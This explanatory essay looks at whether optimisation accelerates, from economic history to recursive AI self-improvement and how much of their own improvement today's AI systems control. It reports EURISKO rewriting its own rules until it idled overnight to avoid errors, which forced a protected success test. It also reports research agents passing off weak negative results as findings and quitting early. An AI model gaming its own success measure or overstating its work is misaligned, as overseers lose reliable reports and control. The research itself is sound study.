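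Ignoring losses and shocks, this means the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If one takes 100 years, the next takes 68 and the one after that 47. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 315 years. Projected forward from 2019, the model has output becoming infinite around 2047, which Roodman treats as a sign that the model leaves something out. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues similarly projected that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

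AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern. When the economy doubles in size, the amount it adds each year rises by a factor of about 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2 under exponential growth.

In Roodman's model, *s*, *B* and *δ* stay the same from the first farmers to the internet. If the model fully explained the speed-ups, there would be little left for Hanson's modes or Yudkowsky's meta-level changes to explain. But it wouldn't support the idea of a constant search either. The usual explanation for this kind of growth is that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea without using it up. The population has grown from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to some 8 billion now, so the resources for human invention have grown about 2,000-fold. Yudkowsky's description of optimisers working at a constant rate could at best apply to a single brain.

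Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution was just chance variation around the same growth curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include the earlier surprises, so something probably did change in the nineteenth century. Growth since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts. He could not run this test for farming, because there are too few early data points to fit the model before about 1500.

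In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel criticised the single-curve view. He named three alternatives in the discussion of his paper. Growth may have come in separate exponential eras, as Hanson thought. Growth in each era may have slowed until a breakthrough started the next. Or growth before modern times may have been irregular, under a rough upper limit, which Garfinkel found most likely.

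Roodman conceded in reply that growth may be best seen as coming in episodes, but objected that Garfinkel had mostly argued against *B* = 1, where growth is proportional to output, and that any *B* above zero still gives runaway acceleration. He also knew of no simple theory that would produce the episodes. Another participant thought farming was the only case with an obvious reason for a sudden change, because the food people grew could quickly overtake the food they found. He thought historians have too many stories about what caused each break in the past 10,000 years.

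A third possibility is that progress within an era doesn't accelerate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) grows by roughly equal steps rather than equal percentages. If it stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2 per cent at first but 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200. He suggests that in the distant past productivity rose along a series of straight lines, each with a different step size. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that statistical comparisons and professional forecasts both favour the additive model for modern economies.

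Yudkowsky expected a search to progress in a straight line if its population stayed constant and the supply of improvements was equally good at every point. His eras would then begin when the steps changed size. But the number of people searching in modern economies hasn't stayed constant. If many more researchers produce the same yearly gain, either the supply of improvements has worsened or the researchers have become less efficient.

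### Speed in the fossil record

The fossil record lets us test this on changes that writing and science could not have caused. Hanson's figure for brains, a doubling of the largest brains every 34 million years, combines two trends from the past 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million.

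The brains of human ancestors seem to have grown much faster. They tripled in size in about three million years, which is a doubling every 1.9 million years, or 18 times the older rate. Mutation, recombination and selection worked in the same way throughout, so this looks like a large speed-up from slope alone, as Yudkowsky would predict.

Rates measured over such different periods aren't comparable. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich collected hundreds of measured rates of evolution and found that they fall steeply as the period of measurement gets longer. Rates from selection experiments lasting a few years were hundreds of thousands of times higher than rates from fossils millions of years apart. A trait that rises and falls many times can change quickly from year to year and still end up close to where it started. This effect could account for all of the 18-fold difference.

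The Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, is a better comparison. Yudkowsky recalled a biologist arguing that evolution was no faster then than now, and that the differences between those early animals look important only because of what their descendants became. In 2013 Michael Lee and colleagues tested this on arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. They estimated rates of change along the branches of arthropod family trees and concluded that bodies evolved about four times faster in the Cambrian than afterwards, and genes about five and a half times faster.

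Sex was by then at least 500 million years old, so it can't have been the immediate trigger. Animals were entering habitats with few competitors, and new predators were putting selection pressure on their prey. Both are changes in slope. The faster genetic change could also mean that mutation rates were higher, which would be a change at the meta level, though only to a setting.

### Data that could separate the two views

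Experiments on microbes come closest to an ideal test, because researchers can vary each factor separately. They can change the slope by moving a population to a new food, the resources by enlarging it, or the efficiency by letting it exchange genes, and then time how fast it adapts. The experiments on sex already do part of this, but the benefit of sex varied so much with the environment that a single figure would not be enough to establish how large the effects of meta-level changes usually are.

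For technology, economists have begun to draw the graph that Yudkowsky asked for. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the progress of several industries with the number of researchers behind it. The number of components on a computer chip had grown exponentially over time, doubling about every two years for decades. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed far less. The study measures resources well, but it doesn't show whether later researchers worked less efficiently or the remaining improvements were harder to find.

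Historians could test the effect of writing by comparing regions. People in the highlands of New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without it, while Mesopotamia, China and Mexico each developed it. If farming regions with writing improved their tools and crops no faster than equally populous regions without it, Hanson's doubts would look justified. In 2011, Jeremiah Dittmar made a similar comparison for printing. He found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, although they hadn't grown faster before. That suggests that changing how people share ideas had a real effect. But he measured city population, which also rises when people move in.

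Better figures for the farming era would help most in determining the shape of growth. In Hanson's model, farming increased world product almost 200-fold while its growth rate stayed the same. With Roodman's value of *B*, the same increase should have raised the growth rate about 18-fold. Accurate enough estimates would show whether farming began an era with a fixed growth rate or was only a point on a rising curve. Historians don't have such estimates yet. Roodman recounts that one widely used set of population figures came with a joking admission that some of them were guesses.

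## What follows when an optimiser can redesign itself?

The growth curves for evolution and human history come from natural selection and human brains, neither of which could redesign itself. In June 2008 Yudkowsky argued that these curves are a poor guide to an AI system that could rewrite its own program. Such a system could change everything that determines which designs it tries, except the machine code and the laws of physics.

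Later that year he gave the example of a system asked to improve a method for storing and retrieving memories. A human programmer who solved this problem would remember things no better afterwards. But if the system uses that method itself, it can install the new version and start its next task with a better memory, so a product of the search becomes part of the system doing the searching. Evolution never worked this way. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but didn't then use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations.

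Yudkowsky called his 2008 argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. It is a reason to distrust extrapolation from the old curves, but it doesn't establish whether the new curve would be steeper or flatter. That depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next one.

### Feeding progress back

Yudkowsky used bonds to show what changes when the output of a process becomes its input. A $100 bond that pays 10 per cent interest earns you $10 a year. If you spend the interest, your total earnings rise in a straight line, to $300 after 30 years. Your holding grows exponentially if you use the interest to buy more bonds, to about $1,745 over the same period.

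A search with constant effort and equally good opportunities is like the bond whose interest you spend. If its effort is instead proportional to its past progress, it grows exponentially. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a common equation that covers both cases and others besides. In its simplest form, the speed of improvement is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*ʳ

where *x* is the system's ability and *r* measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. Starting from *x* = 1, the equation gives these results:

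| *r* | Ability at time *t* | At *t* = 1 | At *t* = 1.9 | At *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | *e*ᵗ | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | 1 ÷ (1 − *t*/2)² | 4 | 400 | Infinite at *t* = 2 |

The last row reaches infinity in a finite time for the same reason as Roodman's model of economic growth. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, and the times (1, ½, ¼ and so on) never add up to more than 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this, since some other limit, such as hardware, would constrain it first.

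### Does self-improvement have to flatline or explode?

Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He thought progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

The equation only partly supports Yudkowsky. For any *r* between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without ever becoming infinite, but its percentage growth rate falls. With *r* = 0.5, for example, the percentage rate has fallen to a tenth of its original value by the time ability has risen a hundredfold. With *r* above 1, the percentage rate rises. Only *r* = 1 keeps it steady, so in percentage terms Yudkowsky is right that steady growth is a special case.

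A system close to *r* = 1 can take a long time to drift away from steady growth. Suppose a system starts by doubling its ability every year. If *r* is 0.9, it takes about 14 years to improve a thousandfold, and by then each doubling takes two years. If *r* is 1.1, it takes about seven years, and by then each doubling takes six months. Both systems change the world a great deal, but their growth slows down or speeds up gradually.

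Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If a system's ability *x* improves at a speed of *x* times the natural logarithm of *x*, a system that starts at 2 reaches about 170 at time 2 and about a million at time 3, but its ability remains finite at every later time. He thinks economists have overlooked such cases because they usually write the speed as a power of *x*.

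Ord draws attention to the *generation time*, the length of one round of building a better system and putting it to work. If each round takes a year, ten years contain only ten rounds, and ability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. If the rounds take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per round adds up to infinity. So an explosion in the strict sense needs rounds that shrink towards zero, and Ord expects growth to slow once they can't get any shorter.

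### Why a compiler stops improving itself

A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine code. An optimising compiler also makes that code run faster, and since a compiler is a program, you can run it on its own source code. Normally this helps only once, because the compiler becomes faster but still makes the same choices, so running it on its source again produces the same code.

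Yudkowsky considered a compiler that usually runs out of time before it has tried every possible improvement. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it can try more of them in the same time. If its gains are proportional to its speed, which is a generous assumption, the second version is 24 per cent faster than the original (1.2 × 20). The third is 24.8 per cent faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25 per cent.

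The improvement levels off because each gain is only a fifth of the one before (20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16, and so on). Yudkowsky calls this ratio *k*. With *k* at 0.9, the same first gain would eventually lead to a total gain of 200 per cent. With *k* at 1, every round adds another 20 points, and the total keeps rising for as long as *k* stays there. With *k* above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

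He borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, enough time for a roughly 16,000-fold increase. The number grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

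For an AI system, rewriting software is like a prompt neutron, and waiting for someone to build a chip factory is like a delayed one. Both might contribute to the same *k*, but at very different speeds. The percentage growth rate rises only if *r* is above 1, which is a stricter condition than *k* being above 1. The Chicago pile passed *k* = 1, and its doubling time stayed at two minutes.

### EURISKO

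In the early 1980s, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could alter its own search. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics proposed new ones, and heuristics could also change one another and themselves. For example, the program went from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to help design computer chips and to design fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before.

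Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO's self-improvement loop was more closed than anything in evolution or human history. Yet after making a few useful changes to its own rules, it stopped finding improvements, even though Lenat helped by removing poor heuristics.

Some of EURISKO's changes to its own rules were harmful. Lenat later recalled that the program sometimes shut itself down overnight. It had made avoiding errors count for as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Lenat had to add a rule that the program couldn't change.

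Lenat thought EURISKO knew too little. In his view, a system can learn only things close to what it already knows, so it needs a huge stock of common sense before it can keep learning without help. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand. Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people rule out most designs without trying them. EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, so it found good changes only slowly.

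Hanson thought Lenat's explanation plausible. Yudkowsky replied that facts are useless without algorithms that use them. Cyc grew to millions of entries over the following decades without producing sustained self-improvement, which counts against Lenat's remedy. Lenat's explanation could still be right, and it overlaps with Yudkowsky's, because an engineer needs a lot of knowledge to rule out a bad design at a glance.

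### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. His *Gödel machine* has one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. It starts with a utility function that measures its success and axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would bring higher expected utility than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite. It can replace any of its software this way, including the proof searcher.

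Yudkowsky accepted this as an example of the kind of loop he meant, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to think. He and Marcello Herreshoff described one difficulty in 2013. Before the machine installs a successor that acts on its own proofs, it should be able to show that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself. The machine would also ignore any useful rewrite for which it couldn't find a proof, and for large programs that could be nearly all of them.

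The Gödel machine still depends on fixed hardware, and its starting axioms and utility function control what it may become. It can change the utility function only if it proves that the change would be good according to the current one. Lenat's unchangeable rule also protected the standard by which EURISKO judged success. So a program may be able to rewrite everything that does the searching, but if it can also freely rewrite what counts as an improvement, it may stop improving at anything useful. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns the searcher, but "no protected level" is too strong a description of a system that reliably gets better.

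### Do improvements get harder to find?

Diminishing returns could stop self-improvement even in a well-designed system. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which useful results grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. Using logarithms to base 2, a million units of work then produce about 20 units of improvement. Adding those 20 units to the original million raises the result by only 0.00003.

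The usual evidence for diminishing returns comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020), which compared progress in computer chips with the number of researchers. It also found that research productivity across the US economy had been halving about every 13 years.

Economists describe this with an equation from Charles Jones's work in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of a technology and *L* is the amount of research labour. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes the percentage growth rate fall.

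But suppose AI systems do all the research, and *A* measures how efficiently they run. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A* and the exponents combine to 1 + λ − β, which is the earlier *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the growth rate then rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if each doubling of research effort is enough for more than one doubling of the technology.

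Bloom's figures put chips and the US economy on opposite sides of that line. Chip research rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of the technology for each doubling of research. For the US economy as a whole, the estimates imply only about a third of a doubling. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the economy-wide rate would be low enough to stop a fully automated loop. The chip figure doesn't show that AI would pass the test, though, because a chip with twice as many components isn't worth twice as many chip designers.

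These models also leave out part of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Ord points out that greater efficiency gives you more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. He therefore treats an efficiency explosion as something like a lower bound, since a system could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against strong diminishing returns is human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence didn't require a brain hundreds of times larger than a chimpanzee's. He argues that if blind selection kept making progress, a system that gets better at improving itself should progress even faster.

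However, he thinks that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over that period. If so, steady progress could hide diminishing returns, as it did in chips. He admits that these returns are hard to measure, and that improvements easy for evolution may be hard for engineers.

He also replies that human research may suffer more from poor teamwork than from a shortage of ideas. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The game is weak evidence of poor teamwork, though, because Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. People can share their thinking only by talking and writing, whereas AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another, which would mean a higher λ in the equation.

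### Knowing which changes to make

Hanson pointed out in 2008 that a system might be free to change itself without having the wisdom to do it well. EURISKO is an example, because its changes to itself left it idle on some nights. Another is the genetic algorithm whose digit strings could set their own mutation rate to zero and end their search.

Discussing Yudkowsky's memory example, the software developer Hal Finney pointed out that even a skilled programmer might not know whether a change was an improvement. A new method might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed system would know what its memory was for and which other tasks relied on it, so it could weigh such trade-offs. He agreed that human programmers would have to do most of the work if the system lacked that understanding.

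Yudkowsky accepts that a weak system would fail to redesign itself, and compares it to a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain. He claims that programmers could improve a system until it understood its own design well enough to continue by itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he adds that this point might come well before the system could match human computer scientists. Its changes might be less intelligent than theirs, but it might make many more of them and use each one immediately. He admits that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

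Hanson doubted that a small, self-contained project could get very far by improving its own tools. In their debate volume, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

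Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that a mouse might make someone 10 per cent better at designing the next computer, but people still had to do nearly all the work, so *k* was below 1. The outcome might have been different, he thought, if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted the 10 per cent figure, and neither man had measured it. Still, the case shows that a loop can include excellent tools and run slowly, because people have to learn the tools, find their faults and design the next ones.

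### Waiting for computers and experiments

A system that knew which changes to try might still have to wait for the results. Suppose a research project takes seven months of thinking and three months of experiments. If AI systems make the thinking a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over three months, a speedup of only about 3.3 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave three months of experiments unless it also reduced the need for them.

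*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this in economic terms. If thinking and computing power are strong *complements*, meaning that neither can easily replace the other, then each AI researcher added to a fixed supply of computers will achieve less than the last. If they are good substitutes, AI researchers could learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully, and self-improvement could continue.

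Yudkowsky agrees that some fields have this problem. If astronomers could think twice as fast, he says, they would mostly be twice as frustrated about waiting for telescopes. But he notes that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that most fields are limited more by researchers than by equipment. He also expects an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, to look for ways round an obstacle. It could invest in faster equipment, though he accepts that building equipment takes longer than rewriting code.

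Work that only people can do may be another limit. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity can't keep growing faster than AI systems take over the remaining human tasks. Growth accelerates only if this automation and the growth in effective computing power are both fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that adds the direct effect of better algorithms on later discoveries to their indirect effect through more capable AI. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent in total, with computers and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates without outside help. Shortages of computers, data or human judgement can later weaken these effects, so the acceleration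 may not last.

Researchers estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require AI research to become at least 15 per cent more productive for each one-point rise in a widely used index of AI capability. They put the gain per point since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 per cent, though they think it has been rising.

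## How much of their own improvement process do today's AI systems control?

No AI system today controls the whole process that improves it, but several can change parts of it. Most of these systems use a *large language model*, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write computer code. An *agent* is a program that lets such a model run commands, edit files and work through a task in many steps. Rewriting an agent's program takes far less time and computing power than training a new model, which can take months, so most experiments in self-improvement change the program and leave the model as it is.

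### An agent that rewrites its own program

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system is a coding agent that edits its own program and tries the new version on a set of programming tasks.

The search started with one agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed rule picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reviewed its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its program. The copy then took the tests, and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The rule favoured agents that scored well and had few offspring, but any agent in the archive could be picked.

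The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One useful change let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another made it try a task several times and pick the best attempt. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all the gain came from better ways of using it.

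The improvements also worked with a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The improvements transferred less well between types of task. An agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the original.

In one of two comparison runs, the original agent wrote all the changes, so the search never used improved agents to make further improvements. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving with the same model and tests. This difference is the best evidence that gains fed back into the search.

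In the other run, agents did modify themselves, but the search kept no archive and always built on the latest working version. One bad change then made later improvements harder, because the search could not go back and try another branch. In the full system, which kept an archive, the line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

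Zhang and colleagues wrote that their system removed the need for a "fixed, handcrafted meta-agent", meaning a separate program that does the improving. But *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, says the earlier system still relied on a fixed procedure that turned test results into an instruction about what to improve next. It also assumed that an agent that got better at its tasks would get better at changing itself. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't get better at editing its own program.

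A *hyperagent* is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the experiments, hyperagents gave themselves a memory that lasted between rounds and a way to track how well earlier versions had done.

To test whether these changes were useful beyond the original tasks, the researchers then took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them improve agents that grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the meta agent, not the accompanying task agent.

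That result is a meta-level change, meaning a change to a search's steps, settings or moves, because the hyperagents improved how the search makes new designs, separately from any one design. The change is also modest, since on Polyglot the hyperagents gained about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Making the procedure editable brought no clear advantage where the older system's assumption already held.

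*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems like this as "fully open-ended", which is too strong. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Other researchers have worked on the rule for choosing parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of each agent's *clade* (the agent and all its descendants). An agent's own score can be misleading, because a high-scoring agent may have no good next steps, like the fitter bacteria that lost in Lenski's experiment. Judging agents by their clades is a kind of lineage selection, much like the rule that Barnett and colleagues imposed on their vials.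 In both cases people chose the rule.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training its own models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better versions of almost any program that can be tested automatically. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. Google's Gemini language models then propose edits based on earlier programs and their scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. The comparison is imperfect because a language model trained on code proposes much better changes than random mutation would.

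*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports several savings inside Google, based on the company's own figures. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres, which would otherwise have gone to waste. Another search improved a *kernel*, a small program that runs a heavily used calculation on AI chips. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

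Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this creates a weak feedback loop. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months, because a saving in training helps AlphaEvolve only once a new model is ready.

AlphaEvolve can change a small part of its own search. Its language model suggests instructions for itself, and these evolve alongside the programs. When the researchers switched this off for a matrix multiplication problem, the results got worse. AlphaEvolve resembles the genetic algorithm in which each string carried its own mutation rate, because in both, selection can change one setting but not the rest of the search process.

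For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning. AlphaEvolve therefore produced optimisers, but none of them altered the loop that produced them.

People also do more of the work than you might expect from a process called automatic. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring needed to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evaluator limits how good a search's results can be, and writing a good evaluator took expertise that the system didn't supply.

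Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the AlphaEvolve system to help design its next AI chips. The company also says that the system took two days to find better rules for managing *cache*, a computer's fast temporary storage, when similar work had taken people months. Google selected and reported these successes itself, but they do show AI helping to improve the hardware it runs on, where improvements come slowly because someone has to manufacture the chips.

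### The laboratory as an optimiser

All these programs leave the language model fixed, but an AI company can change it. If we treat the company as a single optimiser, it searches through training data, training methods and model designs. People and AI systems do the searching together, and each new model can help to build the next one.

AI systems have become much better at parts of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a system has to use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

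It is harder to tell how much faster research has become. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers estimated 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't always mean more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the people checking the code have become the bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it.

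### Research without an automatic test

Company claims about AI research are hard to check from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this contribution.

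They also object that most tests of AI research give agents a fixed number to improve. Agents can do very well at this, and in one such test they trained a small language model faster than the best human-designed method did. But researchers also have to decide which ideas to try, what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an approach, and those decisions rarely come with a score.

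Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, because reviewers disagree a lot and a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted. If a poor paper has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave them to agents and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, and could run its own experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

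The agents failed mainly at managing the search. They started with sensible ideas, close to those in the original work, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both used less than half of their budget and stopped with hours left, although the instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

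The AI systems were better at recognising bad work than at fixing it. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so although the evaluation was fairly good, it didn't steer the search towards better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models. The result is good evidence about these agents in mid-2026, but it can't show how long the weaknesses will last.

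### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues base the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration on two estimates. First, algorithms have to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to add one point to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Second, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so 1 per cent more effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1 per cent. A one-point gain is therefore enough to produce the next only if it increases research effort by about 15 per cent.

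To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up, the figure Anthropic's staff reported, at the end. This gives a gain of 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made research more than nine times as productive over the same period.

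They think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research needs more than labour. Both points suggest that the loop is weaker than 9 per cent implies. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the gain could be higher now because AI systems have recently become much more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

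The conclusion also depends heavily on the estimate of threefold growth in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole process of making a model. If that is right and research effort grew threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. If the staff's true speed-up was only twofold, the gain was about 4 per cent per point, which is too low by either estimate. "Not yet self-sustaining" is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the opposite is also consistent with the data. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI systems for research, for which there are no public figures.

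Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI systems may speed up only some parts of training. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Systems could also get rapidly better at optimising code but not at work that is harder to check.

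### Which parts do people still set?

The four optimisers differ most in what they can do to the language model and to their own improvement procedure.

| Part of the search | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AlphaEvolve | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Agent programs | Agent programs | Programs for a user's problem | Data, training methods, model designs |
| Source of new proposals | AI | AI | AI | AI and people |
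| Procedure for making proposals | Partly editable | Editable | Some instructions evolve | AI and people change it |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed during a search | New with each generation |
| Test of success | Fixed | Fixed | The user writes it | Mostly set by people |
| Choice of what to build on | Fixed rule | Fixed rule in main runs | Fixed rule | Mostly people |
| Purpose and budget | People | People | People | People |
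| Do gains feed back? | Within a run | Within a run and across tasks | Over months, through new models and chips | Over months, through new models |

AI systems now propose many of the changes meant to improve them, and they can rewrite the tools, memory and instructions that shape those proposals. This already gives them more control than any organism has had, since no animal has deliberately changed how its own species mutates. In laboratories, they also help to build their successors, so the underlying language model is protected from their changes only until the next one is ready.

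People mostly keep control of the test of success, for the same reason that Lenat had to protect EURISKO's test. Open-ended research may have no automatic test to hand over to an AI system.

Choosing what to build on may be the next part of the process to change. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with its models' and judged that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a next step is easier than running a whole project, as the two rejected papers suggest, but a laboratory could let a model make many such choices while people still set the aim. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people stay in control of the direction.

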